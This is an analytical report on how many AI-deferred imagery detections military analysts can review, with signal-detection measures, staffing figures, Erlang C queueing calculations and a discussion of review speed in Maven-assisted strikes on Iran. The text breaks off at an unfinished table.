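# Analyst Capacity, Vigilance and Alert Fatigue in Military Imagery and Video Exploitation

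## What a deferred case is and who reviews it

Imagery exploitation means producing intelligence by examining pictures and video and reporting what they show. Military analysts do this with live drone video, aerial surveillance that covers a whole town at once, and still pictures from aircraft and satellites.

Sensors now collect far more than people can look at. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan had more cameras recording than trained analysts to watch them, and nobody reviewed some of the footage. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery. That is a vendor's illustration, but even if the true figure is a tenth of that, hiring could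 not supply enough analysts.

Computer vision software does part of an analyst's work by finding and labeling objects in images. One way to limit the harm from its mistakes is deferral, in which the software labels only the cases it scores highly and passes the rest to a human analyst. Those passed on are the deferred cases, and the deferral rate is their share of all the software's detections.

In an invented example, the software makes 1,200 detections an hour and defers 10 percent of them. Four analysts then receive 120 cases an hour and spend an average of 90 seconds on each. The practical question is whether they can keep giving each doubtful case the time and attention it needs, hour after hour.

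### From sensor to report

Paul, Fendley and Gibbs (2013) modelled the work of imagery analysts for the US Air Force Research Laboratory in *Application of the Augmented Operator Function Model for Developing Cognitive Metrics*. In their account, the process begins when military organisations in the theatre of operations send in requests for information. Staff check whether existing intelligence already answers a request, and if it does not, a collection manager adds it to the plan for a particular sensor. Staff also reduce each request to standard questions, so the analyst never sees the requester's own wording. The sensor then records the place, and a data link carries the imagery to a ground station that may be on another continent.

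Software increasingly examines imagery before analysts do. Rear Admiral Michael Baker of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency for imagery and mapping intelligence, told a conference in June 2026 that when an analyst takes up an image, "the first thing I've done is run computer vision through it". The result helps the analyst know which images to look at, he said, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. In Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI-enabled targeting and intelligence platform, computer vision marks possible targets in satellite or drone feeds with a yellow box, and CSIS describes analysts reviewing and validating the labels.

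The steps between the box and the report are easiest to follow for one object. Say that a drone camera passes over a farm track and the software finds a shape under some trees. It draws a box, attaches the label "truck" and computes a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the strength of the match. Here the score is 0.55. The people who configured the system set a threshold of 0.80, so any detection that scores at least 0.80 goes forward under the software's own label and anything lower joins a queue for human review. The shape under the trees joins the queue. An analyst opens the case, perhaps runs the video back a few seconds, and decides that it is a truck, that it is something else, or that the picture does not settle the matter. If it is a truck and the customer wanted to know about trucks, a report goes out. (These numbers are invented too.)

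Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 defers more cases to analysts, but how many more depends on the day's imagery. Haze or unfamiliar terrain tends to lower scores, so the analysts' work can double even if the threshold stays the same. The score also needs checking against known answers before anyone treats it as a probability, because fewer than ninety of a hundred detections that score 0.90 may be correct.

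Deferral lets analysts correct doubtful labels, but it does not help with objects the software fails to detect. Such an object has no score, so no threshold, however strict, will send it to an analyst. If the software treats a camouflaged launcher as background, nobody will find it unless someone is also watching the imagery itself.

Public evidence that fielded systems follow this scheme is stronger for its general outline than for its details. CSIS's account has analysts validating the software's labels in general and mentions no threshold that would send them only the doubtful ones. In *Sensing the Threat*, however, Pierson (2026), a former director for analysis at NGA, writes that US intelligence and defence organisations still exploit most imagery by hand, with analysts scanning scenes and identifying objects themselves. She credits Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that began applying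 object detection to drone video in 2017, with moving its analysts from exhaustive scanning into supervisory work. But she finds little doctrine on how to handle confidence scores and uncertainty. Analysts answer personally for their judgments, and without such doctrine their organisations fall back on manual review.

Her account is current to January 2026 and covers the whole enterprise, whereas Baker was describing one agency's practice while promoting its plans for AI, so the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Deferral by confidence score is best understood as a design that suits these systems but that their users have not yet written rules for.

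Baker said that NGA structures its analysts' observations and feeds them back into its AI systems. If so, a hurried or careless review can harm both the report and what those systems learn.

### The crew and its imagery

RAND, which does research for the US Air Force, described the standard crew for drone video in its 2012 report *The Future of Air Force Motion Imagery Exploitation*. The researchers visited the ground stations where these crews work, so their evidence is about as close to the real job as public sources get, though it dates from around 2010.

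At least one imagery analyst keeps "eyes on" the feed, watching a single screen continuously. Another crew member, the tactical communicator, exchanges messages with the pilot, the sensor operator who points the camera, and the ground unit that the flight supports. An imagery mission supervisor oversees them. Watching and communicating are separate jobs because crews communicate mostly by typed chat, which the analyst cannot read without looking away from the video. The larger sites usually ran with three or four people, although official standards called for seven, with imagery analysts making up most of the difference.

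No one in that crew reviews deferred cases, because RAND was writing before software did the first pass. The closest equivalent is RAND's proposal to split the work between an "area crew", which would handle everything that needs attention within seconds or minutes, and an "analytical pool", which would take whatever can wait and lend people to the area crew when activity spikes. Analysts clearing deferred cases would use methods like the pool's but have to meet deadlines like the area crew's.

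The imagery that reaches these people varies a good deal by type. Full-motion video runs at television-like speed, 24 frames a second or more, and shows one narrow view, which analysts compare to looking through a soda straw. RAND put its coverage at tens or hundreds of square metres at the resolution analysts need. Wide-area motion imagery covers a larger area at a lower frame rate. Gorgon Stare, the first such Air Force sensor, covered several square kilometres at two frames a second, and operators could divide its picture into ten or more separate views, each about as large as one drone camera's.

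That trade makes wide-area imagery harder for software as well as for people. Paul and colleagues note that at roughly half a metre per pixel, a vehicle covers only a few pixels and may travel several times its own length between frames. Small errors in aligning successive frames can make stationary objects seem to move, so automatic trackers produce many false detections. A unit that defers 10 percent of detections from a wide-area sensor could therefore face far more cases, many of them false, than one that defers 10 percent from a single drone camera.

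Still imagery consists of separate pictures from optical cameras or radar, and it is usually less urgent than video. RAND found that most ground stations regularly pulled analysts off still pictures to cover video when trouble at another site left the stations with extra feeds.

### Watching a feed and clearing a queue

Those analysts moved between two different kinds of work. Analysts monitoring a feed have to notice an event that could happen at any time, perhaps after hours of waiting, and the load comes from staying ready. In case review, each case arrives with a box showing where to look and a question to answer, so the load depends on how fast the cases arrive and how hard each one is.

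Deferral turns part of the first job into the second. The idea predates the current software. In 2012, RAND hoped automatic recognition would one day keep nonhuman "eyes on" the video and cue analysts to the segments of interest, though it judged the technology unready. In *Motion Imagery Processing and Exploitation (MIPE)*, Cordova, Millard and colleagues (2013) recommended using processing software to focus analysts' attention on significant video frames. RAND also expected a "triage" in which a supervisor would pick out the imagery someone must watch live and leave the rest for later. This triage sorts whole streams of video, while deferral sorts single detections within a stream, and a unit could well use both.

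The conversion is only partial, and it has drawbacks. Paul and colleagues interviewed three analysts of full-motion video and watched four wide-area analysts work through simulated missions. The video analysts said they did not multitask at all. The wide-area analysts followed several views and events at the same time, which is already partly like working through a queue. Seven people are too few to generalise from, but they were practising or former intelligence analysts, and the difference matches the demands of working with each sensor.

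The same interviews suggest that people reviewing queued cases might lack a sense of what is normal for the area. In missions that track a neighbourhood's daily routine, analysts said this sense was the key to spotting trouble, yet they could not list the cues they relied on. Someone who watches a market street all morning develops that sense, but a reviewer who opens a queued case and sees a box around a parked van may know nothing of the street. Review software can supply some context, such as the preceding minute of video or yesterday's picture of the same spot, but each addition lengthens the review.

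Deferred cases are also harder than average because the software is designed to keep the easy ones. Drawing on earlier work by Hollnagel and Woods, Paul and colleagues give the example of border control, where a machine checks travellers' identities and passes the doubtful cases to an officer. Little thought goes into how well the officer will perform when every case is doubtful. An analyst's accuracy on ordinary imagery therefore probably overstates how accurate the same analyst will be on a deferred queue.

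### Counting right and wrong answers

The terms for judging such accuracy come from signal detection theory. When a case contains a real target, the analyst scores a hit by reporting it and a miss by not reporting it. When a case contains no target, reporting one is a false alarm and reporting none is a correct rejection. Prevalence is the share of cases that contain a real target.

The invented example has 120 deferred cases in an hour. If 24 of them hold a real target, the prevalence is 20 percent. The table gives invented results at that prevalence for two analysts who each judge all 120 cases.

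| Outcome | Cautious analyst | Ready analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (of 24 real targets) | 18 | 21 |
| Misses | 6 | 3 |
| False alarms (of 96 empty cases) | 12 | 24 |
| Correct rejections | 84 | 72 |

The ready analyst finds more targets and raises twice as many false alarms. Whether that analyst is any better at telling trucks from sheds is a separate matter, and the theory keeps it separate with two measures. Sensitivity is how well an observer can tell targets from non-targets, whatever the observer's readiness to say yes. The response criterion is how much evidence the observer requires before reporting a target. With H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate, and z for the function that turns a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve, the usual formulas are:

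sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The cautious analyst has H = 0.75 and F = 0.125, which gives d′ = 1.82 and c = +0.24. The ready analyst has H = 0.875 and F = 0.25, which gives the same d′ but c = −0.24. They see equally well, but the cautious analyst asks for more evidence before reporting. An instruction from the supervisor might be enough to turn either into the other. Changing from cautious to ready would lower the share of reports that are correct, known as positive predictive value, from 60 to 47 percent. No instruction will raise d′, which takes better pictures, more time or more training.

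See, Schneider and Kuperman (1998), in *Effects of TEL Confusers on Operator Target Acquisition Performance with SAR Imagery*, applied these measures to military still imagery. Ten operators each judged 1,560 simulated radar images, deciding whether a mobile missile launcher was present, rating their confidence and marking its position. Sensitivity fell when the background was cluttered and when the launcher stood end-on to the radar. Adding up to four cargo trucks as decoys did not change hits, false alarms, sensitivity or criterion, possibly because the trucks' radar returns were too unlike the launcher's to confuse the operators. However, operators answered more slowly when the scene contained two or three trucks. These were laboratory trials on synthetic images, with no queue and no customer waiting, but they suggest that some cases at a review desk may take longer without producing more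 errors, so accuracy figures alone would not be enough to identify them.

### Errors against overload

The main difficulty in choosing a deferral rate is that deferring fewer cases saves analysts work but can leave more of the software's errors uncorrected. At 10 percent in the invented example, 1,080 detections an hour go forward without human review. If 4 percent of those labels are wrong, about 43 errors an hour go uncorrected. Deferring only 5 percent would halve the analysts' work, but the software would then keep some lower-scoring cases. If its error rate on the cases it keeps rose to 6 percent, about 68 errors an hour would go uncorrected. Deferring 20 percent would double the analysts' work but might lower the error rate to 2 percent, leaving about 19 errors an hour.

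On those figures, deferring more cases leaves fewer errors uncorrected, provided that analysts correct whatever reaches them. But at 20 percent they face 240 cases an hour, which at 90 seconds each takes six analyst-hours, and four analysts can supply only four. Either cases wait or the analysts hurry and miss targets that they would have caught at a slower rate. The returns also shrink. Raising the rate from 5 to 10 percent sends analysts 60 more cases, about 25 of them errors. Raising it from 10 to 20 percent sends 120 more cases but only 24 more errors, because the extra cases have higher confidence scores and the software is more often right about them.

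## How many cases an analyst can review in an hour

In the invented example, 120 deferred cases at 90 seconds each take three of the four hours of work that four analysts can do in an hour. The 90 seconds are a guess, so the analysts may have less time to spare than this suggests. Public sources record how many people the US Air Force assigns to live video, and experiments from the 1970s tested how many screens one person can watch. There is much less evidence on how long an analyst takes to judge a single detection.

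### Staffing a video feed

The Air Force plans its drone surveillance in combat air patrols, each of which can keep a drone over an area around the clock by using several aircraft. In 2012 RAND counted as many as 192 airmen supporting each Predator or Reaper patrol, including 30 analysts who worked only on its video.

The official crew has seven posts, or seats that must be filled, so the 30 analysts amount to about 4.3 people per post. Filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, an average of 39 hours per person. RAND presents the 30 as a maximum that already allows for leave and illness, so the analysts who are present in any given week work longer than the average. If each analyst is away one week in seven, those present work about 46 hours. A unit that also wants time for training would need more than 4.3 people per post.

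The larger sites actually filled three or four posts per patrol, which takes 13 to 17 people at 4.3 people per post. The unit in the invented example needs about 17 analysts on its roster to keep its four review desks open day and night.

Staffing each view separately becomes impractical when one sensor produces many views. Gorgon Stare had ten or more, and its planned successor, built around a sensor called ARGUS, would supply perhaps 65. The Air Force projected that the total would grow from fewer than 60 views to nearly 4,000 by 2015. RAND calculated that 3,900 views, at 30 people each, would require 117,000 people, about a third of everyone on active duty in the Air Force.

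RAND called the figure of 117,000 a fictitious "scare number". It reached the figure by assuming that every view cut from a wide-area picture needs as large a crew as a drone's own camera, and it knew that nobody could staff the sensors that way. Filling only the usual three or four posts would halve the total, and supervisors could cover several crews at once, as one commander in Indiana already did for four video missions. But RAND considered even half the total untenable. The remaining options were to give each analyst more screens or to have software choose what the analysts look at.

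### Watching several screens at once

Commercial security firms had long ago chosen to give each guard more screens, and RAND asked whether the Air Force should do the same. Its best evidence came from experiments on how many screens a British prison guard could watch, which Tickner, Poulton and colleagues published in 1972 and 1973. The Home Office had installed cameras to monitor prison grounds after a series of escapes in the early 1970s.

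Participants watched staged prison footage in which prisoners mostly did routine chores. Occasionally someone did something suspicious, such as running or paying unusual attention to an outside wall. Participants knew some of the kinds of incident to expect, but not all, and pressed a button whenever they thought they saw one.

With one screen, every participant caught every incident and raised about five false alarms in an hour. With four or nine screens, they caught 83 to 84 percent of incidents, and false alarms rose by 50 to 300 percent. With sixteen screens, they caught 64 percent or less. They were more likely to miss short incidents and those on screens at the edge of the display. The researchers did not explain why detection was no worse with nine screens than with four. They concluded that when no incident may be missed, "only 1 picture should be watched".

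Watching more screens can be the better choice when the alternative is to leave some of them unwatched. If incidents are equally common on every screen, someone who catches 84 percent across nine screens finds about seven and a half times as many as someone who catches all of them on one screen, and someone who catches 64 percent across sixteen screens finds about ten times as many. A shopping centre with two guards might gladly accept the missed incidents, but a crew supporting soldiers in contact with the enemy probably would not, because the one incident in six missed on nine screens could be an ambush.

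At 4.3 people per post, assigning one analyst to each of 65 ARGUS views would take about 280 people, while assigning one to every sixteen views would take about 20.

The experiments differed from military work in that the cameras were not airborne, the footage was staged, and the participants were not trained imagery analysts. Aerial video moves constantly and shows unfamiliar places, so the losses from splitting attention could well be larger. RAND used the results to defend the Air Force's rule of one watcher per screen, but only for video that must be watched live.

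### Signing off a target

Software can screen the rest of the video first, leaving people to judge individual detections. The best-known figure for their speed with such software comes from an officer who told Bloomberg in 2024 that he could sign off 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That is an average of 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes.

An officer who approves a target in 45 seconds is relying on an identification that somebody else, or the software, has already made, so that figure does not include the time an analyst needs to identify an object in an image. Approval comes near the end of a long process. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes this process in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, the rapid-deployment force that developed Maven Smart System through the Scarlet Dragon exercises. Soldiers find possible targets, identify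 and locate them, narrow them down to those they may lawfully attack, rank them and assign them to firing units. Once intelligence analysts have reviewed the images, Maven passes the work to the people who choose targets.

His figure is also one man's estimate, with no error rate or indication of how long he could keep up that pace.

The officer may have saved the 75 seconds by spending less time assembling data or less time examining the target. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that before such software, people spent "like 3 percent" of their time on analysis and the rest on getting the data together. If that was true of this officer, Maven could have cut his time by more than half without reducing his scrutiny of the target. But he may also have looked less carefully because the software had already proposed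 an answer. The hourly rate is the same either way, so we can't use it to determine which happened.

Published accuracy figures do not help much. In tests reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time and analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps about 84 percent. CSIS reports that the system's performance has improved dramatically but gives no new accuracy rate, so these figures are best treated as historical. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Military Times, March 2026) still gave roughly 60 percent, which appears to be the older figure. A single percentage would be a poor guide anyway, since accuracy depends on the imagery. Soldiers told Probasco's team that one algorithm got worse as the weather shifted and that they worked with the developers to improve it.

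Neither percentage is reported with the time the analysts had for each image, so it is unclear whether 84 percent was the result of hurrying or the best they could do.

If 60 percent is the share of the software's labels that are right, the error rate assumed in the invented example is also too low. Of 1,200 detections an hour, 480 would be labeled wrongly. Even if all 120 deferred cases were among them, 360 wrong labels would go forward unreviewed. That is a third of the labels the software kept, compared with the 4 percent assumed in the example. For analysts to see every wrong label, the software would have to defer at least 480 cases an hour, which would take twelve analyst-hours to review at 90 seconds each. The 60 percent may instead measure something else, such as the share of real objects the software found. In that case, part of the shortfall consists of objects that never reach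 a queue.

### The Army's thousand decisions an hour

According to Probasco, Army leaders hope that firing units using Maven will one day make a thousand "high-quality decisions" in an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. She also reports that the 18th Airborne Corps, with about 20 people in its exercises, matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000 staff and is widely seen as the most efficient in US history.

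To meet the aim of a thousand decisions an hour, each of the 20 people would have to make 50, with 72 seconds for each, if they all did nothing else. If only five of them made decisions while the others gathered data and coordinated with the firing units, each decision would get 18 seconds. At the officer's rate of 80 an hour, twelve or thirteen people would have to approve targets without a pause to reach a thousand an hour.

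The weak point in my arithmetic is that Probasco does not tie the thousand decisions to a single cell of 20, and the aim may describe many units working at once. Dismissals can also take far less time than approvals, because an obvious tractor needs only a glance. The aim is therefore possible, but it leaves little time for doubtful cases unless most of the thousand are easy. In a queue of deferred cases, most of the easy ones have already been removed.

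### The pace of the Iran strikes

The US military used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the US and Israeli strikes on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. That is an average of about one target every 86 seconds, and CSIS says it is ten times what was possible before Maven.

The pace then slowed. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate of 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) gives the Trump administration's total as 11,000 by the 32nd day, while *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total at 13,000 after a month. Both totals imply a daily average within the CSIS range.

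Review time can't be calculated from these counts, because they leave out how many people reviewed the targets and when they started. One person checking all of the first day's targets around the clock that day would have had 86 seconds for each. Seven people splitting the targets could have spent ten minutes on each, and a list drawn up over the preceding weeks would have allowed far more time.

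Claims about what the software can handle have the same gap. GZERO Media (2026) cites the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson as saying that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards. At 90 seconds each, 5,000 targets would keep five or six desks busy day and night, which a large headquarters could easily staff. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, which builds Maven Smart System, said that one person had done the planning work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. Working twelve hours every day, that person would have had about five minutes for all the planning on each target. Sankar was promoting his company's product, and he did not say who checked the result.

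People who have studied the system disagree about whether its speed weakens review. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but cites no accuracy measurements to support this. Manson argues that the process now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that the time operators have for review is "exceedingly small", but did not give a figure.

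An official inquiry might establish how many cases analysts reviewed in an hour. On the first day of U.S. strikes on Iran, one strike destroyed a school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told the newspaper that the order for an overwhelming first day had compressed the time for finalising targets. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg's sources as saying that Maven had cut work on lists of proposed targets from hours to minutes. That is the time to produce a list, and it can't be converted into an hourly rate without the number of targets on the list.

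The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November 2026, O'Connor reports. Brest (2026) writes in *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war* that the inspectors general of the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Agency for International Development were starting a broader review of the war in June. Until one of these bodies publishes a figure, planners cannot use the Iran campaign to estimate how long a careful review takes.

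### Trading time for accuracy

A planner who wants to choose a review time has to know what extra seconds buy. In most visual judgments, accuracy climbs quickly at first and then levels off. The analyst needs a few seconds to open the case and find the box, learns a great deal from the next half-minute, and eventually reaches a point where the picture has nothing more to offer. Psychologists often describe this with a curve of the form:

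d′(t) = D × (1 − e^(−(t − t₀)/τ))

Here t is the review time, D is the sensitivity the analyst would reach with unlimited time, t₀ is the time before useful looking begins, and τ sets how fast sensitivity builds up. The table uses invented values (D = 2.0, t₀ = 10 seconds, τ = 33 seconds), chosen so that a 90-second review gives a d′ of 1.82, the same as for the cautious and ready analysts described earlier. It assumes the analyst has no bias towards or against reporting targets.

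| Review time | Cases per analyst-hour | d′ | Judged correctly | Errors in 120 cases | Analyst-hours for 120 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 80 | 1.31 | 74% | 31 | 1.5 |
| 90 seconds | 40 | 1.82 | 82% | 22 | 3.0 |
| 120 seconds | 30 | 1.93 | 83% | 20 | 4.0 |

Going from 45 to 90 seconds takes an extra hour and a half of analysts' time and prevents nine errors. Going from 90 to 120 seconds takes another hour and prevents two more. On these figures, 90 seconds is a sensible choice and 120 is hard to justify, unless missing a target would have very serious consequences.

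The hasty analyst also gives more correct answers per hour, about 60 against 33, because they review twice as many cases. A supervisor who counts completed cases, or even correct ones, will therefore favour haste. But errors rise proportionally more, from about 7 an hour to 20.

Real curves will differ from this one and vary from case to case, and no public source gives a curve for deferred military detections. See and colleagues found that extra trucks in a radar scene slowed operators without making them less accurate, so a strict time limit would probably have caused some errors. A unit could set a typical time but let analysts exceed it on hard cases.

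More time does not help if the analyst spends it on the wrong evidence. Bloomberg's sources said that military records still listed the Minab school as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A reviewer who compared the target with that record would have found a match, even after twenty minutes. Military Times cites satellite imagery, analysed by Amnesty International, in which a wall separating the school from the base appears between 2013 and 2016. The school also had its own website. Checking recent imagery and open sources takes minutes, but it might have caught the error.

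### Calculating hourly capacity

Once a unit has measured its review time, it can calculate how many cases it can clear:

hourly capacity = analysts on duty × share of the hour on task × 3,600 ÷ review time in seconds

Four analysts reviewing for the whole hour at 90 seconds a case can complete 160 cases, but messages, handovers and short breaks take up part of every hour. If those leave 45 minutes for review, the share of time on task is 0.75 and capacity drops to 120 cases, exactly the number that arrive. That leaves no spare capacity, so any busy spell will start a backlog.

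| Review time | 60% of the hour on task | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 seconds | 192 | 240 | 288 |
| 90 seconds | 96 | 120 | 144 |
| 120 seconds | 72 | 90 | 108 |

The table gives hourly capacity for the four analysts. If each case takes 120 seconds, they cannot keep up with 120 arrivals an hour, even if they spend 90 percent of their time on review.

Each term in the formula is easy to get wrong. "Analysts on duty" means people at their desks now, and with 4.3 people per post, a roster of 17 supplies only four. The review time has to be the mean, since a few long cases take up much of the hour. If nine cases take a minute each and the tenth takes six minutes, the mean is 90 seconds but the median is 60, and a planner who used the median would overestimate capacity by half. Review time should also include the time the analyst needs to record a decision and get ready for the next case.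 If a second analyst checks every case, the review time has to include both analysts' time, so capacity halves when each takes 90 seconds.

The formula covers only case review. An analyst who must watch a live feed continuously has no time for the queue, so a unit that assigns one of its four analysts to a feed has three left for review. If those three spend 75 percent of their time on task, they can clear 90 cases an hour.

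A unit can also use the formula to calculate how much time analysts can spend on each case and still keep up. Four analysts who each spend 75 percent of an hour on review have 10,800 seconds in total, or 90 seconds for each of 120 cases. If the software defers 20 percent of its detections instead of 10 percent, they have 240 cases and 45 seconds for each. On the invented accuracy curve, they would then misjudge about a quarter of the cases.

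## How a review backlog grows

In the invented example, the software sends 120 cases an hour to four analysts who together can complete 160. Their utilization, the rate at which work arrives divided by the rate at which they can complete it, is 75 percent. On average one of the four is free, yet about half the cases have to wait. If the software deferred 13 percent of cases instead of 10, the average wait would rise from under a minute to about 14 minutes.

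### Waiting for a free analyst

If a case arrived exactly every 30 seconds and every review took exactly 90, three of the four analysts would always be busy and no case would wait. But real cases bunch together. Five may arrive in a minute as the camera passes a vehicle park, and then none for the next two. Some reviews also run long. Analysts cannot save idle time from quiet minutes for busy minutes, so a queue forms even though the unit has enough people on average.

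The standard mathematical description of such a queue is the M/M/c model, in which the two Ms stand for random arrivals and random service times and c is the number of servers, here the analysts. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out the chance that a new arrival has to wait, for telephone exchanges, and engineers still call his result the Erlang C formula. Gunther (2020), in *Erlang Redux*, sets out the calculation in a few steps. With λ for the arrival rate and S for the average review time:

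offered load: a = λS

utilization: ρ = a ÷ c

chance of waiting: P = A ÷ [(1 − ρ)B + A], where A = aᶜ/c! and B = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!

mean wait: W = P × S ÷ [c(1 − ρ)]

The offered load, a, is the number of analysts the work would keep constantly busy. In the example, 120 cases an hour at 90 seconds each come to 10,800 seconds of work in every 3,600, so a = 3 and ρ = 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. Then A = 3⁴ ÷ 24 = 3.375 and B = 1 + 3 + 4.5 + 4.5 = 13. The chance of waiting is 3.375 ÷ (0.25 × 13 + 3.375), or 0.51, and the mean wait is 0.51 × 90 ÷ (4 × 0.25), or about 46 seconds. That average includes the cases that do not wait.

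The same steps give the other rows of the table, all for four analysts, 1,200 detections an hour and 90-second reviews.

| Deferral rate | Cases an hour | a | ρ | A | B | Chance of waiting | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.21 | 4.19 | 7% | 3 seconds |
| 10% | 120 | 3.0 | 0.75 | 3.38 | 13.00 | 51% | 46 seconds |
| 12% | 144 | 3.6 | 0.90 | 7.00 | 18.86 | 79% | 3 minutes |
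| 13% | 156 | 3.9 | 0.975 | 9.64 | 22.39 | 95% | 14 minutes |

Raising the rate from 5 to 10 percent adds 60 cases an hour and 43 seconds of waiting, while raising it from 12 to 13 percent adds only 12 cases an hour but 11 minutes of waiting. The wait grows faster at higher rates because the analysts have less spare capacity, which is the number of extra cases they could complete in an hour. They have room for 40 more cases at 10 percent, 16 at 12 percent and 4 at 13 percent. A case that has to wait at all will wait, on average, one hour divided by that number. That is 90 seconds at 10 percent, nearly 4 minutes at 12 percent and 15 minutes at 13 percent. At 14 percent, 168 cases arrive each hour, which is more than the analysts can complete. The formula no longer applies, and the backlog grows by about eight cases an hour for as long as the rate lasts.

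The 14-minute wait is a long-run average, and a queue this close to full capacity takes more than a day to settle. Over an eight-hour shift that starts with an empty queue, a standard approximation gives an average wait of roughly seven minutes. Some shifts would have hardly any queue, while others would hand over dozens of cases. If each shift inherits the previous one's backlog, the average wait gradually rises towards 14 minutes.

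Call centres have better records of waiting than most workplaces. In a 2003 review of call-centre research, Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum show the average wait against utilization for 3,867 separate hours at one small centre. The points scatter widely, but when the researchers averaged neighbouring ones, the waits rose gently at first and then steeply, much as the formula predicts. Because answering telephones differs from judging radar returns, these data support the same shape of curve for analysts but are little help in estimating how long imagery would wait for review.

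### Where the formula fits imagery and where it does not

Gans and colleagues also list the assumptions a manager makes by using Erlang C. Arrival and service rates stay constant, and the queue settles quickly. Cases arrive independently of one another, and service times are also independent. Service times follow an exponential distribution, in which most are short and a few are very long. Staff take cases in order of arrival, and no case leaves the queue before it is served.

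The exponential distribution is a more realistic assumption than it sounds. In the earlier example of nine one-minute reviews and a tenth that takes six, the standard deviation equals the mean, as it does in an exponential distribution. Green, Kolesar and Whitt (2006), in *Coping with Time-Varying Demand When Setting Staffing Requirements for a Service System*, cite studies of call centres where service times were not exponentially distributed but had a similar or somewhat larger spread, and they consider the exponential a reasonable substitute there.

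The assumption that cases arrive independently is harder to defend. A single truck driving along a tree line can produce a low-scoring detection every few frames unless the software links them into one case, and haze lowers many scores at once. Clustered arrivals make waits longer than the formula predicts, so the 46-second estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

The example also assumes that the analysts are never interrupted. If messages and breaks took six minutes of each hour, the effect would be roughly the same as lengthening every review to 100 seconds, and the average wait would rise from 46 seconds to about 99. If they took fifteen minutes, the analysts would have no spare capacity and the average wait would keep growing.

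### Surges

In military work, the assumption that fails most often is that the arrival rate is constant. RAND reported "almost hourly fluctuations" in exploitation activity at the Air Force's ground stations, which it attributed to time zones, technical faults, aircraft maintenance and weather.

A daily average hides these swings. Suppose the deferral rate is 14 percent during twelve hours of haze and 6 percent during twelve hours of clear air. The daily average is 10 percent, and a planner who used it in the formula would expect waits of 46 seconds. But by the end of the hazy period, about 96 cases would be waiting, and a newly deferred case would wait 36 minutes. Green and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the day into short periods and applying the formula to each, rather than staffing to the daily average. This works well when service times are short and the system is rarely overloaded.

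During an overload, simple subtraction works better. Green and colleagues call this a fluid model, because it treats cases as if they flowed in and out at steady rates. If arrivals in the example double to 240 an hour for 30 minutes, perhaps because the aircraft crosses a town, the analysts still complete 160 an hour. The backlog therefore grows by 80 an hour and reaches 40 cases when the surge ends. Arrivals then return to 120 an hour, which leaves spare capacity of 40 an hour, so the analysts need an hour to clear the backlog. The longest wait is 15 minutes, for a case that arrives as the surge ends. Over the whole 90 minutes, the 240 cases that arrive wait an average of seven and a half minutes.

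Recovery depends heavily on how busy the analysts were beforehand. At a normal deferral rate of 12 percent, the same doubling leaves a backlog of 64 cases, which takes four hours to clear. At 13 percent the backlog is 76 cases and takes 19 hours to clear, by which time another surge has probably begun. At 5 percent the doubled flow is only 120 cases an hour, and no lasting backlog forms.

The queue is also longest well after arrivals peak. Green and colleagues show this with a model that combines the real pattern of calls at a financial-services centre with an artificially small staff of 180, who could together answer 1,800 calls an hour. Calls exceeded that rate from 7:30 a.m. to 2:30 p.m., so the queue kept growing until 2:30, although calls were already arriving at about 2,000 an hour by 9:00. A supervisor who waits for a long queue before asking for help will therefore ask late.

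Extra analysts help most when they arrive early. If two more join the four 15 minutes into the surge, they raise capacity to 240 cases an hour and hold the backlog at 20. If they stay on after the surge ends, the six analysts clear the backlog in ten minutes.

RAND meant its "analytical pool" to supply extra analysts when a crew needed them. It illustrated the idea with a fictional 24-hour scenario over a Baghdad neighbourhood, loosely based on operations in 2006. The area crew starts the day with five people and has ten by noon, when two teams are clearing roads of bombs. At 4:30 p.m. a ground unit reports mortar fire. One more analyst joins from the pool to help search recent footage for the launch flash, and four more crew members follow when two patrols set out for the site. By the end of the day the crew is back to five.

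RAND points out that the extra people needed for a surge must already be on site, working on something that can wait. It expected the volume of video to grow until the Air Force could no longer keep enough people on hand for the largest surge, and it left open how much surge capacity would be reasonable. Some officers already defended the official seven-person crew as a reserve for busy periods.

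### One queue or several

The pool also shortens waits when there is no surge. Suppose the four analysts split into two pairs, each with its own queue and half the cases. Utilization stays at 75 percent. For each pair a = 1.5, A = 1.125 and B = 2.5, so the chance of waiting is 1.125 ÷ (0.25 × 2.5 + 1.125), or 0.64, and the mean wait is 0.64 × 90 ÷ (2 × 0.25), or about 116 seconds. That is two and a half times the wait in a single queue for all four, because one pair can sit idle while cases pile up for the other.

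| Arrangement, all at 75% utilization | Mean wait |
|---|---|
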